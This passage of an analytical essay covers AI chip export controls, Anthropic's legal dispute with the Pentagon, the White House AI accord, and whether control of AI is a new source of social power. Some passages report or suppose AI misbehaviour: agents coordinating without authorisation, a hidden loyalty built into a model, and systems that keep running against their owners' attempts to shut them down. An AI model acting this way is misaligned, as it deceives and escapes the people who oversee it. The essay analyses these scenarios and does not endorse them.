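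The same committee revealed that the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some approvals look careless. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix, whose listed address was an empty building. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. A licensing requirement can stop a sale only if officials have the time and freedom to check who is buying.

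### Why so few chips arrived

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to buy domestic processors and depend less on American technology.

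China let in the first H200 chips for ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

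For much of 2026, China blocked more H200 chips than the United States did. This hurt Chinese companies, which needed the computing power. The Chinese government apparently accepted that harm to avoid relying on a supplier that a foreign government could cut off.

American policy then became stricter again, despite resistance. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who say that Trump approved new curbs three times but that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled them. Senior officials can evidently delay a president's decision, and this delay helped Nvidia.

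The Commerce Department issued new rules on 16 November. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere also need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Previously, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting chips that never entered China.

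The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, even though the US government still allowed some sales. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long. US export policy may change again. Trump has suggested that Nvidia could sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best available, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this of older Nvidia chips.

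The governments used political power, through licences and border controls, to stop these sales. American political power extended to Taiwan through an economic network. Nvidia has economic power over its customers and can refuse to sell to them, but it needed permission from two governments before it could deliver the chips. Huang's lobbying won him a licence to sell, which shows that economic power can also change political decisions, but the lobbying could not make China accept the chips.

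China can retaliate with economic power. Its commerce ministry has promised countermeasures if the new curbs go ahead, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Nobody has used military power, though fear of China's army is a main reason for the controls. A war over Taiwan could stop chip production for everyone.

### Models that anyone can download

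Governments can block shipments of chips much more easily than they can stop the spread of model files. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the most capable models. A company or government that cannot get the best model can therefore soon download a comparable one, and that model's developer cannot switch off the copy.

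A school or tax office would hardly notice a four-month difference, but it could be decisive for someone looking for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, says the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". If so, four months could cover several generations.

Open-weight models still need chips to run. One organisation can run a downloaded model on a modest number of processors, but serving millions of people takes data centres. Export controls can therefore limit how widely a Chinese company uses AI even when they do not limit which model it has. The short lag does not show that the controls have failed. Several leading open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese, and nobody knows how good their models would be with unlimited access to American chips.

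The gap could widen if developers stopped publishing their best weights. A government or company that uses open models still depends on their developers to release new ones, though it keeps the copies it already has.

### Enforcing the rules through Nvidia

The November rules require the US government to know what happens inside data centres in other countries, which its officials cannot freely enter. Nvidia has offered to do some of this monitoring. *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (Teleamazonas, 2026) reports that the company said on 30 November it would apply the rule on data centres worldwide. Foreign companies that rent out AI computing will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies each chip's identity and location. Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites in person.

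The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, but the US government approved nearly nine times as many chips for Chinese companies in six months. Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia also does not show who is renting it. Enforcement will still depend on data centres keeping records of their customers and on people checking those records.

Mann's concept of infrastructural power applies within a state's own territory, but here a state is trying to carry out a decision in other countries, using a private company's software. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of Social Theory*, argues that the concept has been influential but needs re-evaluation. Export controls suggest that it would have to cover a state's reach beyond its borders and account for who owns the means of that reach.

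Stokols and Kollar (2025), in *Extended state infrastructure power in an age of networked competition*, use the cases of Thailand and Taiwan to argue that a state's infrastructural power depends on key domestic firms. In Thailand, the conglomerate CP Group has used its connections in China to act as a go-between for the two countries, which has helped it win state infrastructure contracts. Stokols and Kollar call this networked form of authority "extended state infrastructural power". The term describes Nvidia's role well, because the government extends its reach through the company and the company helps decide how the rules work, as Teter's call with US agencies showed.

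In Mann's account, feudal kings also governed through lords who owned the means of governing, but those lords had soldiers and could fight a king who threatened their position. Nvidia has no soldiers, and it needs export licences from the government. Still, the government would find Nvidia hard to replace, because no other company could easily report on Nvidia's chips.

An owner may also disagree with the state, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, its customer. Engelsberg Ideas' *Infrastructure power* describes how Elon Musk's control of critical networks lets him affect how, and sometimes whether, Ukrainian forces strike back at Russian troops. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows observe that AI infrastructure is now aligned with both concentrated private ownership and state procurement.

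### What Anthropic refused

Federal contractors have used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Department of Defense in 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports.

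The dispute was largely about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. Under the department's terms, Congress, the courts and military lawyers would set them, and a supplier could not add its own. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Under Anthropic's terms, the company could refuse uses that the law allowed.

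Negotiations failed. In February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label allows the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using a supplier's products in defence work. Anthropic's lawyer said the government typically reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

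The department made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) says that a determination dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March. The delay matters because Anthropic also argued that the department had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
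|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge suspends the designation | 8 April: appeals court refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | Anthropic could restrict what the model does, whatever its motive |

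### Two courts, two answers

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She saw no good basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She found the designation both invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional act of retaliation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

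The Washington court considered what Anthropic was able to do. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", in a decision quoted by MeriTalk. Its final ruling in September upheld the designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

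That ruling rested on fairly ordinary facts. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, though Anthropic later resolved those problems.

An army has good reason to worry about software that might refuse a task during an operation. But every developer trains its own model, and most can update it. If that is enough to make a supplier risky, the department could probably exclude any AI company it quarrelled with. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit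 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The majority would probably answer that Anthropic, unlike some other suppliers, had openly built restrictions into its product and had an unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this openness counted in Anthropic's favour. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the kind of risk that the law covers. Her view gives companies a better incentive, since a supplier that expects punishment for stating its limits may keep quiet about them.

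After the September ruling, Hegseth wrote on X, "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic said it disagreed and pointed out that another court had already found the parallel designation unlawful. On 18 November the government asked the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless Anthropic wins there or in the Supreme Court, contractors who use Claude in defence work risk breaking their contracts.

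### What each side could stop

Anthropic could keep the Pentagon from using Claude in ways the company opposed, but it could not prevent surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could buy another company's model or run an open-weight one. Anthropic's leverage was economic and lasted only as long as the Pentagon had difficulty replacing Claude. This difficulty lasted at least some months, since the Pentagon began removing Claude early in 2026 and was still doing so in late September.

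The department did not get Anthropic to drop its limits either. It used political power to shut the company out of defence work, which goes further than declining to buy its products. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the court in May that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. The designation also affects companies that are happy with Claude but want to keep their defence contracts. It is a warning to other AI developers too, whether or not the government intended it as one.

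The courts could stop the government, at least under one of the two laws. This is a check on political power, but the courts are part of the state and took months to stop the government. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for Anthropic and its customers.

Anthropic also tried to win support for its principles, which is a form of ideological power. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to hear its case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The theologians said the company's position agreed with Catholic teaching. Such support may help Anthropic recruit staff and keep customers, but it does not oblige the military to buy Claude.

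The dispute was about military power, which was less important as a means of winning it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on civilians, and in a more automated army the company that builds the model might be able to refuse instead. Anthropic's refusal alone achieved little, just as Google's departure in 2018 did not end Project Maven. If all the leading developers had set the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use an older open model or build its own.

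### The White House accord

The US government has been much less demanding about the safety of AI models in general. On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has 308 words, as Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) notes. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

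1. Internal controls monitor models in training and use, for example to keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they should test.

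Each company runs all four layers itself or pays for them. Its own board decides what to do if the auditor finds a problem, and may have to choose between heeding a safety warning and going ahead with a profitable release. The company can fire the staff who do the internal checks. In October three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". This is only their account, but it shows why a control that depends on employees is weak. Robinson said the accord was "no substitute for hard law".

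Little progress was visible by early December. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company should have formed its internal team and hired an auditor. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. These are mostly promises to set up a process, so a company could meet every deadline without changing a model or delaying a release.

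The accord is still useful if it gives independent auditors access they lacked before. Companies know far more about their models than officials do, and detailed rules could soon be out of date. But an auditor's report can restrain a company only if someone outside the company can read it and act on it.

The government kept its existing powers when it signed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and is expected to demand documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report within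 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by 1 February 2027.

The FTC's powers could give the voluntary promises some force. The agency polices deceptive business practices, so if a company falsely told customers that it met the accord's standards, the FTC might treat the claim as deception and take legal action. The company's own board would then not be the only check on whether it kept its promises.

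## Is control of AI a fifth source of power?

A company such as Anthropic can affect an army, a ministry, a software firm and a political campaign on the same day if they all use its model. Few suppliers have had that kind of reach, so it is reasonable to ask whether control of AI is a source of power separate from Mann's four.

The claim that people who control AI have a new source of power is easy to confuse with the claim that AI systems hold power themselves. A source is a means of getting others to act, and a holder is whoever uses it. The British East India Company was an unusual holder of power, but its means, trade and armies, were old. AI systems could likewise become powerful by familiar means. Control of AI could also give people a new source of power, even if no AI system ever acts on its own behalf.

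### Mann's criteria for a source

In *Response to the critics*, Mann (2016) says his four sources share three features. Each generates its own networks of interaction. Each has "its own distinct logic of development", meaning that it changes for reasons of its own. None can be reduced to another, although in practice they are often entwined. Mann did not propose these features as a test for new sources, and the judgments about AI below are not his.

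Military power helps show what the criteria mean, because many theorists treat it as just a part of the state. The Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala (2015) says that Mann's history repeatedly justifies separating the two, since different groups often held military and political control. His examples include the Roman Empire, and postwar Western Europe and Japan, where elected governments ran their countries but relied heavily on American forces for defence. Domhoff (2012), in *An Invitation to a Four-Network Theory of Power*, adds that most states in history did not control all the armed forces in the territory they claimed.

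The criterion of a separate logic of development is the hardest to apply. In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) wrote that his networks have some causal autonomy but do not have "logics of development", because they are too closely entwined. Ten years later he said that they do have such logics. None of his four sources develops in isolation, so it seems safest to require only that a source changes in ways that people with other kinds of power did not plan and cannot easily stop.

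| Criterion | How military power meets it | What control of AI would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Its own networks | Armies, militias and gangs hold their members together through discipline and shared danger | People cooperate because of AI itself, and not only because a firm pays them or a state orders them to |
| Its own logic of development | Weapons and tactics change through rivalry between armies | AI changes in ways that owners and governments did not plan and cannot easily stop |
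| Irreducibility | An army can overthrow the government that pays it | Someone with little money, no office, no troops and no following gets others to act by controlling AI |

### Earlier attempts to change the list

Mann's critics were proposing changes to his list years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Jack Goldstone complained in 2006 that Mann had left scientific knowledge out of his explanation of the rise of the West. This is a modest correction because it only adds a missing cause, and something can change history, as a drought can, without being a source of social power.

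Schroeder (2016), in *Mann's globalizations and their limits*, argues that "technoscientific culture" is a separate source of power. Research often develops in directions that nobody ordered, and rival laboratories can use a discovery whatever its funders would have preferred. There is therefore a good case that science has its own logic of development. Scientists also have their own networks in journals, conferences and universities.

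It is harder to show that scientific knowledge is a source of power irreducible to the other four. Scientists can tell others what is possible, but they rarely get anyone to act without the help of a firm, a government or an army. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but their knowledge became military power when an air force could deliver the bomb, and by then other people were deciding where to drop it.

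Schroeder would also shorten Mann's list. In his introduction to the same collection, he refers to "the four (or, in my view, three) sources of social power". His chapter covers cultural, economic and political processes, so he apparently treats science as part of culture and does not count armed force as a separate source. AI would hardly need a new category under that scheme, because influence over what people know would be cultural. But the scheme would blur the distinction between political and military power, which helps explain the failed coup in Moscow in 1991, when the plotters held the political offices but could not get enough soldiers to obey them.

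Heiskala (2016), in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, prefers six sources to Mann's four. He adds natural and artefactual power and renames ideological power "cultural". In a Finnish essay, *Pitäisikö yhteiskuntatieteet avata?* ("Should the social sciences be opened?"), he judges Mann's scheme too narrow for today's most pressing problems. AI would presumably belong under artefactual power, since artefacts are things that people make.

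Heiskala's extra category is a useful reminder that material things affect what people can do, but it would group AI with ploughs, dams and roads. Someone who controls a dam may become very powerful by threatening to flood a valley or cut off its water, but we can already describe this as economic power, or as military power if the threat is to drown people. To show that control of AI is different, one would need an argument about AI in particular.

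Schroeder's and Heiskala's chapters both appeared in *Global Powers* (2016), which Schroeder edited and which ends with a reply by Mann. According to the book's index, Mann discusses technology as a source of power on pages 286 to 288 and Heiskala's six sources on the pages that follow. The published summary of his reply keeps the four sources and does not mention technology, so readers need the chapter itself to learn his reasons. The index gives only a hint of them, by also listing science and technology under collective power, which can grow without any change in who gives the orders.

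### Why leave out kinship?

In *Reply to Michael Mann*, the journalist and scholar Anatol Lieven (2016) makes a different complaint, that a history of power that begins with the earliest organised societies cannot validly leave out kinship. According to Lieven, Mann dismisses kinship as a feature of "primitive" societies. Lieven's counterexample is India, where politicians gather votes through kin groups and political dynasties are common. He also suggests that President Xi's campaign against corruption in China is partly an attempt to stop the Communist Party from becoming a hereditary elite.

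Kinship seems to meet all three criteria. Families and clans are networks, and they grow by birth and marriage. A cousin may also help someone who has no money, office or weapons to offer in return. If it does meet them, Mann must be excluding it by some further standard, most likely how much of a large society a source can organise. Domhoff says openly that people form organisations for many purposes, but that only four of these purposes matter much in generating power across a society.

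AI could easily become important enough for Mann's list, but it may turn out to be a very effective way of using the four existing sources rather than a fifth source. Mann's sources are the kinds of organisation that power depends on, so a technology can be enormously important without being one of them.

### The Digital Gorilla

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) defend in detail the claim that AI systems hold power themselves. They argue that laws misclassify AI when they treat it as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They want to treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The title refers to the proverbial 800-pound gorilla that sits wherever it likes.

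Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not claim that AI is conscious or should have the rights of a person. They compare it with a corporation, which has no mind of its own either. Other people were already negotiating with corporations and trying to restrain them, and the law came to treat corporations as actors because that was practical. On this view, an AI system is an actor if it meets three conditions:

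- Others have to organise their behaviour around what it does.
- They treat its outputs as decisions or actions that require a response.
- They cannot easily bypass or override it.

One of the paper's examples is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account. Markets do not qualify, although they influence nearly everyone, because a market results from many people's choices and nobody can point to a decision it made. An AI system has clearer boundaries. It produces particular outputs, and a regulator can examine it or order changes.

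Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues then list five "modalities", or ways of exercising power, and cite Mann's first volume among their sources for the list. The table matches each with its nearest equivalent in Mann, a comparison the paper does not make.

| Modality | Nearest source in Mann | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Economic | Buy goods and direct the flow of resources |
| Epistemic (control of data and information) | Ideological | Generate data and draw inferences from it |
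| Narrative (influence over opinion) | Ideological | Select what people see, or keep them company |
| Authoritative (accepted as legitimate) | Political, in part | Make decisions that people have delegated to it |
| Physical | Military, and the state's police | Control robots and machinery |

Mann uses "authoritative" to describe power that works through commands, whereas *The Digital Gorilla* uses it to describe power that depends on people accepting that someone has a right to decide.

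The paper argues that AI systems are actors, but gives them the same five modalities that people, states and enterprises already use. If this is right, AI systems would be a new kind of holder of Mann's four sources of power, not a fifth source.

Whether AI systems are holders of power yet depends on who is trying to override them. The paper describes how the British government used an algorithm to assign grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams. The algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. Those students could not override it, so for them it met all three conditions. Ministers overrode it after a public outcry and went back to teachers' assessments. Amazon similarly scrapped a recruiting tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's".

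In both cases the owner had the final say, which suggests that the power belonged to the owner. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues partly agree, calling AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative" of the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. But they argue that a system can become so embedded that removing it is very disruptive. Staff learn to work with it, procedures change to suit it, and other software comes to depend on it. Britain's welfare department, for example, paused only parts of a system that had flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud.

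An owner who depends on an AI system too much to switch it off has less control in practice than in law. But the people who maintain and update the system gain much of the control the owner loses. Similarly, organisations that find it hard to remove an old payroll program worry about the power of the one contractor who still understands it, rather than the power of the program itself.

AI agents are better candidates for independent holders of power than grading algorithms, because they can take many steps that nobody specified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another without authorisation. To hold power independently, AI agents would also have to keep operating after their operators tried to stop them.

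This verdict could change if an owner tried to shut a system down and failed. The clearest evidence would be a system that kept running for months against its owner's wishes, using money, computers or human helpers it had obtained for itself. A system that was merely expensive to replace would not be enough evidence.

### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and several colleagues describe large AI models as cultural and social technologies, and think it is a mistake to see them as agents in the making. A social technology, in their sense, is a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, and their other examples include markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A language model connects its user with the people who wrote the texts it learned from, although the user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

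Markets and bureaucracies make large societies manageable by simplifying them. A price summarises how much people want a good and what it costs to supply, and a census form reduces a family to a few boxes. Language models also simplify what many people have written. Every such summary leaves something out, and the omissions help some people and hurt others.

The grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago illustrates Farrell and colleagues' argument. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load, which made a national market possible. The grades also let the owners of grain elevators, the large stores where farmers sold their crop, mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers suspected they were losing money, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical. People who lose out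 because of an AI model's summaries could find it even harder to explain what has happened to them.

This account counts against both claims. People have long talked about "the market" or "the bureaucracy" as if it had intentions, so their talking about AI this way proves little. Mann also did not treat markets and bureaucracies as extra sources of power. Markets are one form of economic power, while churches, companies, armies and states all have bureaucracies. If AI is like a bureaucracy, it is a way of organising that holders of all four kinds of power can use.

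The comparison also suggests that subordinates may keep some influence after AI has taken over their work. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, so the central government took more grain than the countryside could spare, and more than 30 million people starved. A ruler who relies on AI to summarise reports still depends on whoever writes them. Officials who can no longer refuse an order might still deceive the system that monitors them, so automation could make them more obedient but leave the ruler less well informed.

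The comparison with markets is weaker for AI agents, because an agent can receive instructions, write a program and send it to someone, and a market cannot. *The Digital Gorilla* is right to separate AI from markets on this ground. Bureaucracies are a closer match because they also take instructions and issue decisions, but their officials have careers and interests of their own, which they often pursue against their superiors' wishes. If AI agents consistently pursued their own interests in this way, the comparison with bureaucracy would become a reason to count them as actors.

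Farrell and colleagues expect even much more capable models to leave out information, because all statistical models perform worse in unusual cases. They are probably right, but this would not stop such models from becoming powerful, since most rulers in history have been badly informed about the people they ruled.

### How today's AI measures up

AI has networks of researchers, chip makers, cloud companies and customers. Wages and contracts hold almost all of them together, so they look like economic networks with an unusual product. Developers of open-weight models are a partial exception, because some share their work without payment. But they have little power over one another, because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it without doing what another developer wants.

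The case is stronger on development. Better models help produce their successors, and at Anthropic Claude already leads about a quarter of that work. Competition also pushes companies to release models they might otherwise delay. Still, progress depends on investors, a few factories and governments' permission to sell chips. Printing and steam engines also improved in ways nobody planned, so this kind of technical momentum is common among important technologies. On a weak reading of the criterion, AI partly meets it.

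The clearest reason not to count control of AI as a fifth source of power is that it can be reduced to the other four. A campaign uses AI to persuade voters, a software company to cut its labour costs, an army to choose targets, and a police force to find suspects. Each already had one of Mann's four kinds of power, and AI changed how many people each needed and what those people could do. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also fits Mann's categories, since a supplier withheld a product and a government used its legal powers in response.

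The best argument for a fifth source is about knowledge. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that epistemic power is "upstream" of the rest, because control of information helps companies compete, governments set their agendas and armies find targets. Schroeder's argument about technoscience has similar implications. If doctors, judges, investors and generals all came to rely on a few AI models to judge what was true, the models' owners could influence decisions throughout society without paying or threatening anyone or changing anyone's values.

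Mann would presumably call control over what AI models tell people ideological power, as he does when a church controls what people believe. The fit is imperfect because his definition concerns meaning, norms and ritual, and a general can accept a model's estimate of enemy strength without adopting any values from it or remembering which company made it. If most people came to rely on models in this way, that would be a good reason either to widen the definition of ideological power or to add a fifth source.

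Choosing between these options would require cases where control of AI was separate from the other four sources of power, as military power became separate from political power in Rome. A useful case would be a developer that had lost most of its money and political allies and had no popular following, but whose AI's answers still determined what governments and companies did. Another test would be whether they obeyed the developer when they opposed what it wanted. If they changed supplier instead, the developer would have had ordinary market power.

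A weaker kind of evidence would come from disputes in which several sources of power favored different sides. If control of AI regularly decided such disputes against richer, better-armed and more popular opponents, Mann's list of four sources would be incomplete, but no dispute has yet been decided this way.

### Money, writing and conversion

A common-sense argument for treating control of AI as a fifth source of power is that it can be converted into the other four. The same model can write sermons, run a warehouse, plan an attack and assess tax returns. On this argument, something so flexible must be more basic than any of the four.

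Mann's four sources of power can also be converted into one another. Domhoff points out that economic power can buy political influence, armies can conquer governments, and religious power can generate military power, as he suggests it did in the Iranian revolution of 1979. He borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's comparison of power to energy, which changes form without any one form underlying the rest. Convertibility therefore can't show that AI is a separate source, because we would expect it of anything that helps people gain power.

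Money is even more flexible than AI, since a person with enough of it can hire soldiers, preachers, lawyers and programmers. But it is not on Mann's list, because it works only inside networks that produce goods, honour contracts and accept payment. Domhoff traces money to routines of exchange that grew into markets, and governments later took over issuing it. A millionaire on a desert island has no economic power, and neither does the owner of a warehouse of chips that no organisation uses.

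Writing is a closer comparison, since it also helps people store knowledge and coordinate at a distance. Temple scribes used it for accounts, kings for laws, merchants for contracts and priests for scripture. It transformed all four kinds of power but was not a source of power by itself. Open-weight models could spread AI much faster than the alphabet spread writing, although their users will still need chips, which are harder to obtain than the clay that scribes used.

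Unlike money or writing, an AI agent can do some of the work itself, so its owner needs fewer people to agree. A payment gets work done only if someone accepts it, and a written order only if it reaches someone who will carry it out. This difference is a better explanation than AI's flexibility for why AI could change the balance of power. It applies within each of the four sources, so a ruler with loyal automated soldiers, for example, would still have ordinary military power.

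The comparison with money and writing would fail if AI gave its controllers power outside the organisations that use it. For example, a developer might build a hidden loyalty to itself into every copy of its model, including copies that rivals had bought and tested. No mint or school of scribes had that much control over what others did with its product. The developer would still act through armies, companies and ministries, but it could use their power for its own ends without commanding them.

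### An AI that runs its own supply chain

All these verdicts are based on the assumption that AI needs people. That would be false if a group of AI systems ran the mines, chip plants, power stations and data centres it depended on, used robots for repairs and designed its own successors, and no person or government could switch it off. Nothing close to this exists, since even the leading developers depend on other companies for their chips.

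Such a group would easily meet the criterion of separate development. Its need for energy and materials would determine what it built next, whatever human investors or voters wanted. It would also have its own networks, in the sense that its parts would communicate and cooperate.

It is less clear whether these would be social networks. Mann says that his sources are embodied in "real networks of people", but this group would include no people. If it ignored humans, it would affect them much as a changing climate does, and Heiskala's natural power might describe it better than any of Mann's categories. If it bargained with people or gave them orders, it would be taking part in social life, and Mann's definition would have to expand to include it, as the law had to expand to include corporations.

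Even then, it would be hard to show that the group's power was irreducible to Mann's four sources, because the group could get humans to act by paying, threatening, persuading or governing them. It would resemble a foreign empire, which can be a catastrophe for the people it conquers without adding a new source of power. The group would also hold power in its own right, because no owner could claim that power.

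This makes the second claim much easier to establish than the first. Enough independence would make AI a new holder of power, but no amount would by itself create a new source. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will lose leverage, and that would happen whether the system ruled through four sources of power or five, so the distinction would be little comfort to people living under it.

The intermediate cases matter more for now. An AI system could run a company's purchasing, hire contractors and pay its own cloud bills while humans still mined the copper and repaired the power lines. Those workers could refuse, though they might not know they were working for an AI or that anyone wanted them to stop. A legal owner could probably still close the company's accounts. As AI took over more of these tasks, the people doing the rest would have more leverage, until no human workers were needed.

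Replacing all of its own hardware would be a demanding test of whether an AI system held power independently. Chips fail and become obsolete, so a system that had only seized an existing data centre would eventually stop working. If it replaced its chips, its power supply and the machines that made them without willing human help, there would be a very strong case for treating it as an independent holder of power. Showing that control of AI is a fifth source of power would require different evidence, namely that people did as the system directed although it had not paid, threatened, persuaded or governed them.
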